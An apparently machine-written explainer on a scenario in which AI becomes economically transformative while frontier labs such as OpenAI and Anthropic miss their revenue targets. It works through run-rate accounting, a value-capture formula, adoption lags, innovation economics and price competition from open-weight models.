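# Transformative AI capability with low revenue for frontier model developers

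## What the scenario is, and what developers earn and forecast

In this scenario, artificial intelligence transforms the economy, but the companies that build it miss their revenue targets. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, points out that model providers may fail to capture the returns even on a highly productive technology, because firms that control the manufacturing or distribution it depends on may take some of the profit. Developers and their investors mostly plan for better models, more customers, and revenue that rises with both.

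Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016. He defined it by its consequences, so a system need not resemble a human mind, and a highly capable system that hardly anyone used would not qualify.

The scenario concerns what would happen to developers' income if AI became transformative, and does not assume that the models on sale today already are. Those models can do a good deal. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, suggest that coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks, reached a critical threshold around the end of 2025. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 could also operate a computer for its user. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s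 disappointing debut*, quotes an early tester who called that feature "nuts" in a good way but did not recommend the model over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

### Three meanings of low revenue

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company or institution that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. Lab revenue is what outside customers pay a lab for its models and the products built on them. People who call this revenue low may mean quite different things.

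Some people use "low revenue" to mean a small dollar amount. By this measure, OpenAI's revenue was low in 2022, when it launched ChatGPT and reportedly took in $28 million, but it is not low now. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to You and Bye, who find that both are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster.

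Others use "low revenue" to mean a small share of what AI is worth to its users. Value created is the most that all users together would pay rather than go without AI. Value capture is the part of that sum that a given party receives as income. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $1,000 for a contract review, and a model does it for $5 in usage fees. The developer captures half a percent of the value created, and the rest stays with the firm or passes to its clients. Nobody records value created in their accounts, and estimates of anything similar tend to come from people who are selling shares. Anthropic pitched investors on an addressable market of $30 trillion, which is the sum it could collect if every possible customer bought and is roughly the GDP of the United States. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, reports that analysts considered the estimate as much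 marketing as math. $105 billion is about a third of one percent of that estimate.

The last meaning of "low revenue" is revenue below target, where the target is a developer's own forecast or internal plan for a given date. A company can earn record sums and still miss its target, as OpenAI reportedly did in November 2026, when its annualized revenue was about 20% below internal expectations. Anthropic reportedly exceeded its projection. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cited investor reports that Anthropic was projecting at most fourfold growth for 2026. That would have raised its revenue from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to at most $36 billion, but it reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Whether revenue misses a target therefore depends partly on how ambitious the target was. Revenue can also be low in one sense and not in another. For example,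 $150 billion in 2028 would be an enormous income but well below Anthropic's reported projection for that year, and it could be a large or small share of the value created.

Decoupling means that capability and value created rise while lab revenue stays low or falls short of its targets. This could happen in several ways. A rival may publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run. Products may also become so alike that sellers can compete only on price, which is called commoditization. Both push down the price at fixed capability, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of model performance at a given time. Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily reduce revenue, because customers may buy more of it. The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when price falls by one percent. A price cut raises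 revenue if elasticity is above one and lowers it if elasticity is below one. Income may also go to the owners of compute (the chips, data centers and power that train and run models) or to companies that build applications on top of the models. Finally, a developer may keep its best model for its own use, or a state may take control of it, leaving outside customers with less to buy.

### Revenue, profit and valuation

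Lab revenue is different from profit and valuation, and Anthropic's revenue and profit were far apart in the third quarter of 2026. The company published its results in November in an amended prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and a charge for a charitable program, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue. Its net loss, which includes all other items, was $23.3 billion.

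Most of that last figure came from convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. When the company's value rises, it owes the noteholders more, and it records the increase as a loss. A very large reported loss can therefore mostly reflect investors valuing the company more highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point about the first half of the year, when Anthropic had an accounting loss of about $80 billion and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

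A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, and it depends on guesses about later years. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They rose as high as $114.99 that day, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The drop cut the valuation by roughly $350 billion, or about five years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, in a few hours when the business itself can hardly have changed.

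Peterson works backwards from valuations to the revenue that would support them. In 2026 funding rounds, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years, converts it to cash at an assumed margin, discounts that cash to the present and adds a value for all later years, then solves for the year-ten revenue at which the total equals the valuation. With a 15% discount rate and a cash margin that rises to 25%, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion in revenue in year ten and Anthropic $1.47 trillion, and roughly three quarters of the value would come from cash earned after that year. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the requirements fall to $347 billion and $386 billion. Because the required revenue differs nearly fourfold between these two sets of assumptions, a valuation alone does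 not show how much revenue investors expect.

### How developers charge, and what their figures count

Developers earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models. A subscription gives one person use of a model for a regular fee, and a business seat is a subscription that an employer buys for a member of staff. Metered access charges by the token, the industry's unit of model use, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Metered customers usually connect their own software to the model through an API, an interface for sending it requests. Advertising is a newer source, and the money comes from someone other than the user. Peterson also lists possible future sources of income, such as payment for a completed result, license fees, royalties, and ownership stakes in businesses that sell AI-assisted discoveries.

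The mix of revenue varies by company. Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from token usage and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. Metered revenue is price multiplied by tokens used, so it changes immediately when the price is cut or usage jumps. By contrast, a subscriber who asks ten times as many questions pays the same fee, unless the plan has limits, while the developer spends more on inference (running a trained model to produce output).

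Most published figures are run rates, also called annualized revenue, which scale up recent revenue, usually one month's, to a full year. OpenAI reported about $2 billion in monthly revenue in March 2026, a run rate of $24 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue in any year so far. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was just under $4.6 billion. There is no standard way to calculate a run rate. Forlini notes that companies may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her publication how it calculates its figure. Epoch AI warns users of its company database not to treat any single data point as completely reliable, and adds that some reports give annual recurring revenue rather than run rates, which leaves out one-off sales.

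OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently when customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, which keeps part of the payment. If a customer spends $100 and the platform keeps $30 (an invented split), OpenAI books the $70 it receives (net accounting), while Anthropic books the full $100 and counts the platform's $30 as a cost (gross accounting). The two companies would end up with the same cash, but Anthropic would report 43% more revenue. You and Bye describe this difference and note that it inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Peterson finds too little public information to adjust the figures consistently and uses them as reported.

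An outsider therefore cannot say exactly how far Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, and any total for the two combines figures calculated on different bases. The total's growth may also be slightly overstated, because Anthropic, whose basis gives higher figures, supplied about 15% of the total at the start of 2025 and about 62% by August 2026. This can explain only a small part of the sixteenfold increase.

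### The record and the targets

The combined run rate of the two companies tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew by a further factor of 3.5 in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye think growth may already have been slowing within 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again. But they caution against taking such calculations literally because the dates and amounts are so uncertain. Other dedicated model developers add little to the total, since each of those they checked had a run rate below $1 billion. Google, which also sells frontier models, is not included.

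Anthropic's filing gives firmer evidence of a slowdown because it reports actual quarterly revenue. Growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold over a year, but sales appear to have been rising more slowly than that by the end of the third quarter. Four times that quarter's revenue is $68 billion, barely above the $65 billion run rate reported for the end of July. Either sales grew little in August and September, or the July figure was too high. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals' and expects growth to pick up again. The company wrote of its revenue in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

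Anthropic's private projections are bolder. It expects revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to two unnamed people familiar with its finances (Wang, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). Analysts at Goldman Sachs, which was helping to sell Anthropic's shares, forecast much more, about $685 billion by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Because the Goldman forecast is not Anthropic's own target, revenue below it would not count as a miss in the sense defined above.

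OpenAI's reported goal is a revenue run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report of a private presentation that projected a total deficit of $278 billion in the company's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, from 2026 to 2030.

| Measure | Period | Amount | Source |
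|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined run rate | Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | You and Bye |
| Same | Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | You and Bye |
| Same | Start of 2026 | $30 billion | You and Bye |
| Same | August 2026 | $105 billion | You and Bye |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Nolan |
| Same | Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Nolan |
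| OpenAI, expected run rate | End of 2026 | $70 billion | Dina |
| Anthropic, projected revenue | 2028 | $190–200 billion | Wang |
| Anthropic, Goldman Sachs forecast | 2030 | about $685 billion | Stanciuc |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 75% a year from its third-quarter pace to reach the company's 2028 projection. That is slow compared with growth since 2023, but very fast by any other standard. Reaching Goldman's figure would then take growth of nearly 90% a year for two more years, at a size few companies have ever reached, unless Goldman also expects more revenue in 2028 than Anthropic does. A shortfall would be costly because Anthropic has already committed to about $895 billion in future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

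## The steps between what AI can do and what its developer is paid

Anthropic's ability to meet those commitments depends on how good its models are, and also on how much of the money in AI ends up with the company. Peterson describes the last stages of that path with a short formula. Final customers, meaning people and businesses that use AI rather than resell it, spend some amount S in a year on AI software and services, including finished work that AI has carried out. A fraction c of that spending reaches the companies that provide models, and a fraction s of what they receive goes to the developer in question. The developer's revenue R is therefore

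R = S × c × s

plus any income from other payers, such as advertisers. Peterson applies the formula to OpenAI and Anthropic together, to see what share of all AI spending their valuations would require, but it works equally well for one company. He counts each dollar once, at the final customer, so sales from one model provider to another drop out.

As a rough estimate of S, he cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that spending on AI software and services will reach $1.038 trillion in 2026. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August was about a tenth of that. Their share of final spending may be somewhat higher, because Gartner's total may count some money twice by including sales between businesses.

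Customers rarely pay the full worth of what they get. If V is the value created and f is the fraction of it that users actually pay, then S = V × f, and users keep the rest as surplus. The whole chain is

R = V × f × c × s

The law firm in the earlier example, which valued a contract review at $1,000, might buy it for $50 from a legal-software company that spends $5 of that on tokens. Then f is 5% and c is 10%, and the lab still receives 0.5% of the value.

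The same multiplication can be applied to a whole economy, again with invented numbers. Suppose AI creates $10 trillion of value a year. If users pay 20% of that value, model providers receive 40% of what users pay, and one developer receives half of the providers' share, the developer's revenue is $400 billion. If those figures are instead 5%, 20% and 25%, its revenue is $25 billion, which is less than Anthropic took in during the second and third quarters of 2026. The models are equally capable and equally useful to their users in both cases, but revenue in the second is one-sixteenth as large because f is a quarter of its earlier value and c and s are each half of theirs.

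The terms affect each other, so the chain is more useful for finding where a loss occurs than for predicting one. A developer that raises its price may increase f but reduce V, because some customers stop using the model or never start. Peterson notes that usage fees raise production costs for businesses that adopt AI, and that access fees can make adoption unprofitable. A developer can also raise c by doing customers' work itself instead of selling tokens to a firm that does it, though it may then keep less of each dollar as cash.

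### Release, permission and adoption

A model that nobody uses has a V of zero, however capable it is. For a model to be used, the developer has to release it, regulators and the customer's lawyers and security staff have to allow it, and people have to change how they work.

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can already review old files and pick out anomalies. But the authority must legally justify every adverse decision, and taxpayers can appeal, so a better model helps only a little. They also point to the digitization of American hospital records. The government spent $27 billion on it under a program that began in 2009, and more than a decade later, physicians spent roughly half their day filling in those records.

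Most American businesses do not yet use AI. Between 17% and 20% used it from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau survey reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts later results by firm size. By early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was 21% to 24%.

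These figures count any use of AI in the previous two weeks, so they are a poor measure of how much the firms use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the same survey, finds that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

Other counts run much higher because they cover different firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Its data come from Ramp, a business payments company, and describe the businesses in Ramp's own transaction records, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms already used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment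 or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. The survey predates most of the labs' revenue growth in 2026, so the effects may be larger by now.

Slow adoption delays revenue, while price competition can reduce it permanently. Suppose a lab would earn $100 billion a year once every interested customer had adopted its model. If adoption takes five years instead of two, the lab misses its targets and forgoes some income in the meantime, but its annual revenue still reaches $100 billion. If a rival forces it to halve its price and usage stays the same, its annual revenue reaches only $50 billion and stays there. In the early years, the lab's accounts could look the same in both cases.

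A delay can also cause a lasting loss. The price of a fixed level of capability may fall while customers are still arranging approvals, so they end up paying less for the same thing. The lab may also run out of money before the revenue arrives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this second danger to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He suspected that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, but thought it could take one or two years, or at a stretch five. A lab has to reserve compute a year or two ahead. If it commits to $1 trillion a year of compute because it expects $1 trillion in revenue, and then earns $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

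Patel doubted that slow adoption explains much, calling the idea "cope". An AI can read a company's files in minutes, and a company can run many copies of a model it has already vetted. That should make an AI easier to take on than a new employee, and companies hire people all the time. If Patel is right, slow revenue mostly means that the models cannot yet do the job. Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An individual developer can start using it at once, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups because it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and managers have to justify the cost and plan the rollout. Both groups get the same product, so the delay is good evidence that something other than capability slows adoption, though a lag of months could not by itself explain years of missing revenue.

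### What users pay and what they keep

Nobody has measured f for the whole economy. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues provide most of what is needed to estimate it for American consumers. In March 2026 they surveyed about 1,900 users, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the answers they fitted a demand curve, which shows how many users would keep their access at each price. The average user would have wanted $124.50 for the month, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users.

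This sum is a surplus on top of what users pay, because someone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare it with the main vendors' worldwide consumer revenue, which was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Even if Americans had paid all of that, it would be less than 8% of the surplus and the payments combined. For 2024, Collis and Brynjolfsson put the American surplus at $97 billion and American revenue at roughly $7 billion, which makes f just under 7%. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes these figures from their *Wall Street Journal* article. The surplus has kept growing since, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion in July 2026. The average user's valuation had slipped a little since March, and the growth came from new users.

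These percentages are rough and could be too high or too low. V depends on what people would pay to get something, but they usually demand more than that to give it up, so the true f may be higher. The offers were also hypothetical. The estimate leaves out any value above $500, an offer that 12% of respondents refused, and this omission could make the true f lower. The 2025 revenue figure is based on a forecast Gartner made in the middle of that year. Businesses, which supply much of the labs' income, may pay a quite different fraction.

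The spread of the answers suggests one reason why f is low. The median user wanted about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. A minority of users value AI very highly, but if a developer set a single monthly price to match, it would lose most of the others. Metered pricing should do better, since how often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they valued it.

### Why innovators usually keep little

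The economist David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why innovating firms often earn little from an innovation while customers, imitators and other companies benefit. One cause is imitation. An innovator whose technology is easy to protect, like the secret formula for Coca-Cola syrup, has time to build a business around it. But some technology is almost impossible to protect, like the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints. Strong protection is the exception, according to Teece's revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*.

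An innovator also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution channels and after-sales service. If these are general-purpose, it can rent them from many suppliers on good terms. If they are specialized and another company controls them, that company can demand part of the profit. Teece writes that if that company has a complete monopoly and the technology is easy to copy, it could conceivably take all the profit.

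His main example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and brought to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold medical equipment, could meet those needs, and they developed competing scanners. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

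Garicano and Saa-Requejo also use the case as a warning to AI labs, but they say EMI put all its revenue from the scanner back into staying ahead. On that account, EMI failed to turn revenue into profit, whereas Teece describes a company that lost its customers. Teece's account is more detailed and better fits EMI's loss of market leadership, but an AI lab could fail in either way.

In the revenue chain, imitators lower f by driving prices down and lower s by taking customers. The owners of complementary assets lower c if they collect customers' payments and pass only part of the money on to the lab, as the legal-software company does in the example above. If the lab pays them instead, those payments reduce its profit.

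How well labs can protect their technology is uncertain. Teece says a trade secret is useful only if a firm can sell its product and still hide how the product works. A lab that sells access to a model through an API can do this, since customers never see the parameters. But Patel remarked to Amodei that few technologies spread as fast as advances in AI algorithms.

#### Nordhaus's estimate

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that innovators in the American economy after the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation over time. The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes his method. When technology improves, either profits rise or prices fall, depending on how much of the gain the innovator can keep. Nordhaus modeled what he called Schumpeterian profits, those above the normal return for investment and risk. They depend on how fast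 innovation raises productivity, what fraction of the gain the innovator captures in the first year, and how quickly that fraction shrinks as patents expire and rivals catch up. He put the first-year fraction at 7% and its rate of decline at 20% a year.

Most of the drop from 7% to 2.2% comes from erosion. Suppose that society's gain from an innovation lasts forever, the innovator's part shrinks by 20% a year, and a discount rate of 9% reduces the weight of later years. The innovator's share of the total is then 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2%. (The 9% is inferred from Nordhaus's result.)

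Nordhaus applied his estimate of the share of gains that innovators keep to the technology shares of the late 1990s. If companies in computing, software and telecommunications could have kept 90% of the gains from faster innovation, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Under his own estimate, it should have risen by only $400 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators capture a tiny fraction of the gains.

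The 2.2% cannot be used in place of f × c × s, because it measures only profit above a normal return, while revenue also has to cover compute, staff and capital. A lab could receive 20% of the value its models create, spend all of it on compute, and earn no Schumpeterian profit. A low f is a different result from a low share of excess profit, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their comparison of revenue and surplus consistent with Nordhaus's finding.

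An average for the whole economy may also be a poor guide to a handful of firms with a scarce product. It covers both fields like weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge for it, and patented drugs, whose makers may keep much of the gain. Amodei compares AI with cloud computing, where the cost of entry is so high that three or four sellers share the market and make moderate profits. A lab may also renew its lead by releasing better models faster than rivals can catch up, as long as it can pay for the next one. But the average could also overstate what AI developers keep. The NBER summary mentions some evidence that innovators in computing and the internet kept even less than others, because imitators followed quickly and information is cheap to copy.

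Industries that needed huge investment are perhaps a closer comparison. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur studied six of them and found that the builders of railroads, electricity networks, telecommunications and airlines rarely captured much of the value they created. Cloud computing and advanced chipmaking did better. Cloud providers made it hard for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC nearly monopolized the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to create enormous value and ask whether labs will capture even a small percentage of it. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns in railroads, electricity and telecommunications. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence about AI, because governments mostly don't regulate its prices.

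### Which term each mechanism lowers

Some costs reduce a developer's profit without directly affecting its revenue. The largest is compute. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, well over its revenue for the year, according to the Reuters reporting that Peterson cites.

Cloud platform fees can reduce a developer's reported revenue or only its profit, depending on the accounting method. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through cloud marketplaces, and the platforms charged about $351 million, or 16% of those marketplace sales. Because Anthropic uses gross accounting, the fees reduced its profit but not its revenue. Under OpenAI's net accounting, they would have reduced revenue by lowering c.

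| Mechanism | Term it lowers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | V, for a time | Customers have not yet put the model to work |
| Models withheld from sale or used only in-house | V for outside customers | The developer offers them less to buy |
| State control | V, or f if the state sets the price | A government limits who may buy the model or dictates terms |
| Rival and open-weight models | f, s and c | Prices fall, customers switch, and companies that host open-weight models may keep the payments |
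| Falling prices for AI | f, though V may rise | Each use costs less; total spending drops if usage grows too little to make up for it |
| Falling prices for the work AI does | V | A business will pay less for a tool whose output sells for less |
| Users' bargaining power | f | Buyers hold out for a price far below what the model is worth to them |
| Applications and distributors | c | They collect the customer's payment and pass on part of it |
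| Compute owners | None directly; profit falls | The developer pays them out of its revenue |
| The cost of training the next model | None directly; profit falls | The developer spends its revenue on staying ahead |

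## Competition from open-weight and rival models

A rival model can reduce a lab's revenue without taking any of its customers, because the lab may have to cut its price to keep them. Suppose two labs have equally good models, and each spends $1 on inference per million tokens and charges $5. If one lab drops its price to $4.90, customers have no reason to stay with the other. The other lab then drops to $4.80, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $1, below which both would lose money on every sale. Economists call this Bertrand competition. When products are identical, two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

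If usage doesn't change, the two labs' combined revenue falls by 80%, although their models are as capable as before. In the revenue chain, V stays the same and f falls to a fifth of its earlier value. Marginal cost excludes training, so a lab that spent $10 billion training a model recovers none of that money at a price of $1.

### Do AI models meet the conditions?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling inference meets "an unusually pure version of the conditions" for this result: similar models, similar costs, easy switching, no collusion, and sellers who can reach the whole market and change prices freely.

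OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed near the frontier, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see how little separates their models. LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. According to 心怡's 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* ("The bigger the capital spending, the shorter the lead"), fewer than 25 points separated the four leading developers. A gap of 25 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time. First place changed hands 21 times in 39 months.

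Yet customers do not treat models as interchangeable. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway, a service that passes requests from customers' programs to many developers' models. In July 2026, Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of everyone else's, and Anthropic still collected 65% of the money, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Few people would pay that much extra for an identical product. (Vercel values every request at list price, so private discounts could make the true gap smaller.)

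Narayanan and Kapur point out that the labs have adopted each new training method at nearly the same time and so spend similar amounts for a given quality of output. Followers, however, may spend much less on training. 心怡 puts the training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model at about $5.6 million, less than a tenth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Cheaper training does not change the marginal cost of a token, but it lets a follower survive at prices the leader could not.

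A data center can serve customers almost anywhere, so labs lack the local monopolies that protected some railroads. But a lab gains nothing by cutting its price if it doesn't have enough spare chips to serve the customers it would win. Narayanan and Kapur accept that capacity may be short today and expect the shortage to pass. Until it does, this condition is only partly met.

Switching models on a gateway takes one changed line of code. Three in four of Vercel's heavier users changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Large customers who buy directly may not find it much harder to switch, since Peterson notes that many of Anthropic's reportedly lack long-term contracts. 心怡 disagrees, arguing that companies stay once a model is part of their daily work, and cites a statement by Anthropic's finance chief that customers who paid $100 last year paid an average of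 $500 this year. That figure shows that customers are using more, which they might do even if they could easily switch.

Export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks, until July 1. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway then returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Demand for the model's abilities survived the interruption much better than particular customers' habits did.

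The leading labs seldom change the prices of their existing models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the daily list prices of 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a gateway that many software developers use. Open-weight models accounted for 242 of the month's 252 price changes. None of Anthropic's 16 models had changed price since the record began in August. A closed lab usually changes what customers pay by releasing a new model at a new price, but it can also cut an existing model's price in response to a rival. 心怡 reports that OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% in June 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to o3's performance at a quarter of the price.

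Open-weight models fit Bertrand's assumptions best, because several companies can host the same weights and sell the same product. Even so, their prices did not fall steadily. Across all models, overfeed.news counted 129 price cuts and 123 increases in November, and half of these changes returned a model to a price it had had within the previous month.

#### The cost of the buildout

Narayanan and Kapur calculate that labs could not make up for thin margins with higher sales volume. Companies may invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that in five years, they would need $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion in annual profit, which at a 5% net margin would require $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The higher revenue figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

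The calculation probably overstates the revenue needed. A net margin is what remains after all costs, which normally include depreciation, the yearly charge for writing off buildings and equipment. If the owners write off $4 trillion over five years, their costs already include $800 billion a year, which revenue must cover before there is any net profit. Suppose running costs are another $800 billion (an invented figure). A 5% margin would then require revenue of about $1.7 trillion, a tenth of the lower estimate. That is still sixteen times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, though other companies would earn part of it.

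Infrastructure industries can end up with thin margins once capacity catches up with demand. American railroads returned an estimated 15% a year through 1860, but many later went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit. Cloud providers and TSMC avoided thin margins. The cloud providers charged customers to move their data out and signed them to spending commitments. Kshirsagar replies that regulation held returns down, but this does not explain every case. His list does not include airlines, and overbuilding seems the simpler explanation for the telecommunications crash because capacity had grown so much.

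### What a better model can charge

If one model is better than its rivals, its developer can charge more, up to a limit. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a user if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A rival's model succeeds 90% of the time and costs $1, so it leaves the user with $89 on average. The leader's model succeeds 95% of the time. The user will choose it only if it also leaves at least $89, so the leader can charge at most $6. In general:

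highest price = rival's price + (leader's success rate − rival's success rate) × value of the task

| Leader's success rate | Rival's success rate | Rival's price | Leader's highest price | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | $1 | $6 | $89 |
| 99% | 98% | $1 | $2 | $97 |
| 95% | Cannot do the task | None | $95 | $0 |

The highest price the leader can charge depends on its lead over rivals, not on how capable its model is. Between the first row and the second, the leader's model improves, but its lead shrinks from five points to one. The user gains $8, and the leader's highest price falls by two-thirds. In the last row, the leader's model is no better than in the first, but the leader can charge almost sixteen times as much. Developers could therefore make AI far more useful every year and still earn less from each task if their rivals improved slightly faster.

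Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A customer who never leaves a frontier lab can still threaten to switch to a cheaper model when negotiating prices.

A small lead in reliability can justify a much higher price on a long task. If a task has 50 steps and each one must succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 61% of the time, while a model that gets 98% right finishes about 36% of the time. If the task is worth $100 and the rival model costs $1, a customer would pay at most about $25 for the better model, compared with $2 if the task had only one step. Real agents take many steps. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports an average of 112 turns per conversation for automated users in October, against six for human users. The value of reliability on long tasks may help explain why Anthropic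 received more than 80% of what Vercel's customers spent on coding agents in July.

Cheap checking has the opposite effect. Suppose the user can tell at no cost when an answer is wrong and can try once more. A model with a 90% success rate then succeeds 99% of the time, and one with a 95% rate succeeds 99.75% of the time. The leader's ceiling in the first row drops from $6 to less than $2 per attempt. (These calculations assume that one failure does not make another more likely, which is generous to the weaker model if it keeps making the same mistake.)

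### How close the open-weight models are

Revenue therefore depends on the size of the lead, and people disagree about how large it is. Epoch AI found that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These measurements do not support Grogan (2026), who asserts in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models have already reached frontier performance, so that training a large model no longer gives lasting protection from competitors.

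That finding dates from May, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later findings for particular skills. Open models trailed by about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in October in cybersecurity. The overall lag in October 2025 was around three months, so open models have at least not been closing the gap. The gap may also be larger than public scores suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

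An open model six months behind the frontier may still be good enough for work that customers were buying from a frontier lab six months ago, so the length of the lag does not directly determine how many sales the lab loses. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do much of the programming and agent work that drove Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it attracted wide attention in January 2025.

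*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter in October 2026, a million tokens cost an average of $0.084 for open models and $0.52 for closed ones, or 6.2 times as much. But customers who buy closed models may be choosing larger ones for harder work. According to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, an open model costs about a third as much as a comparable closed one. If both figures are right, price differences between similar models account for only about half of the sixfold gap.

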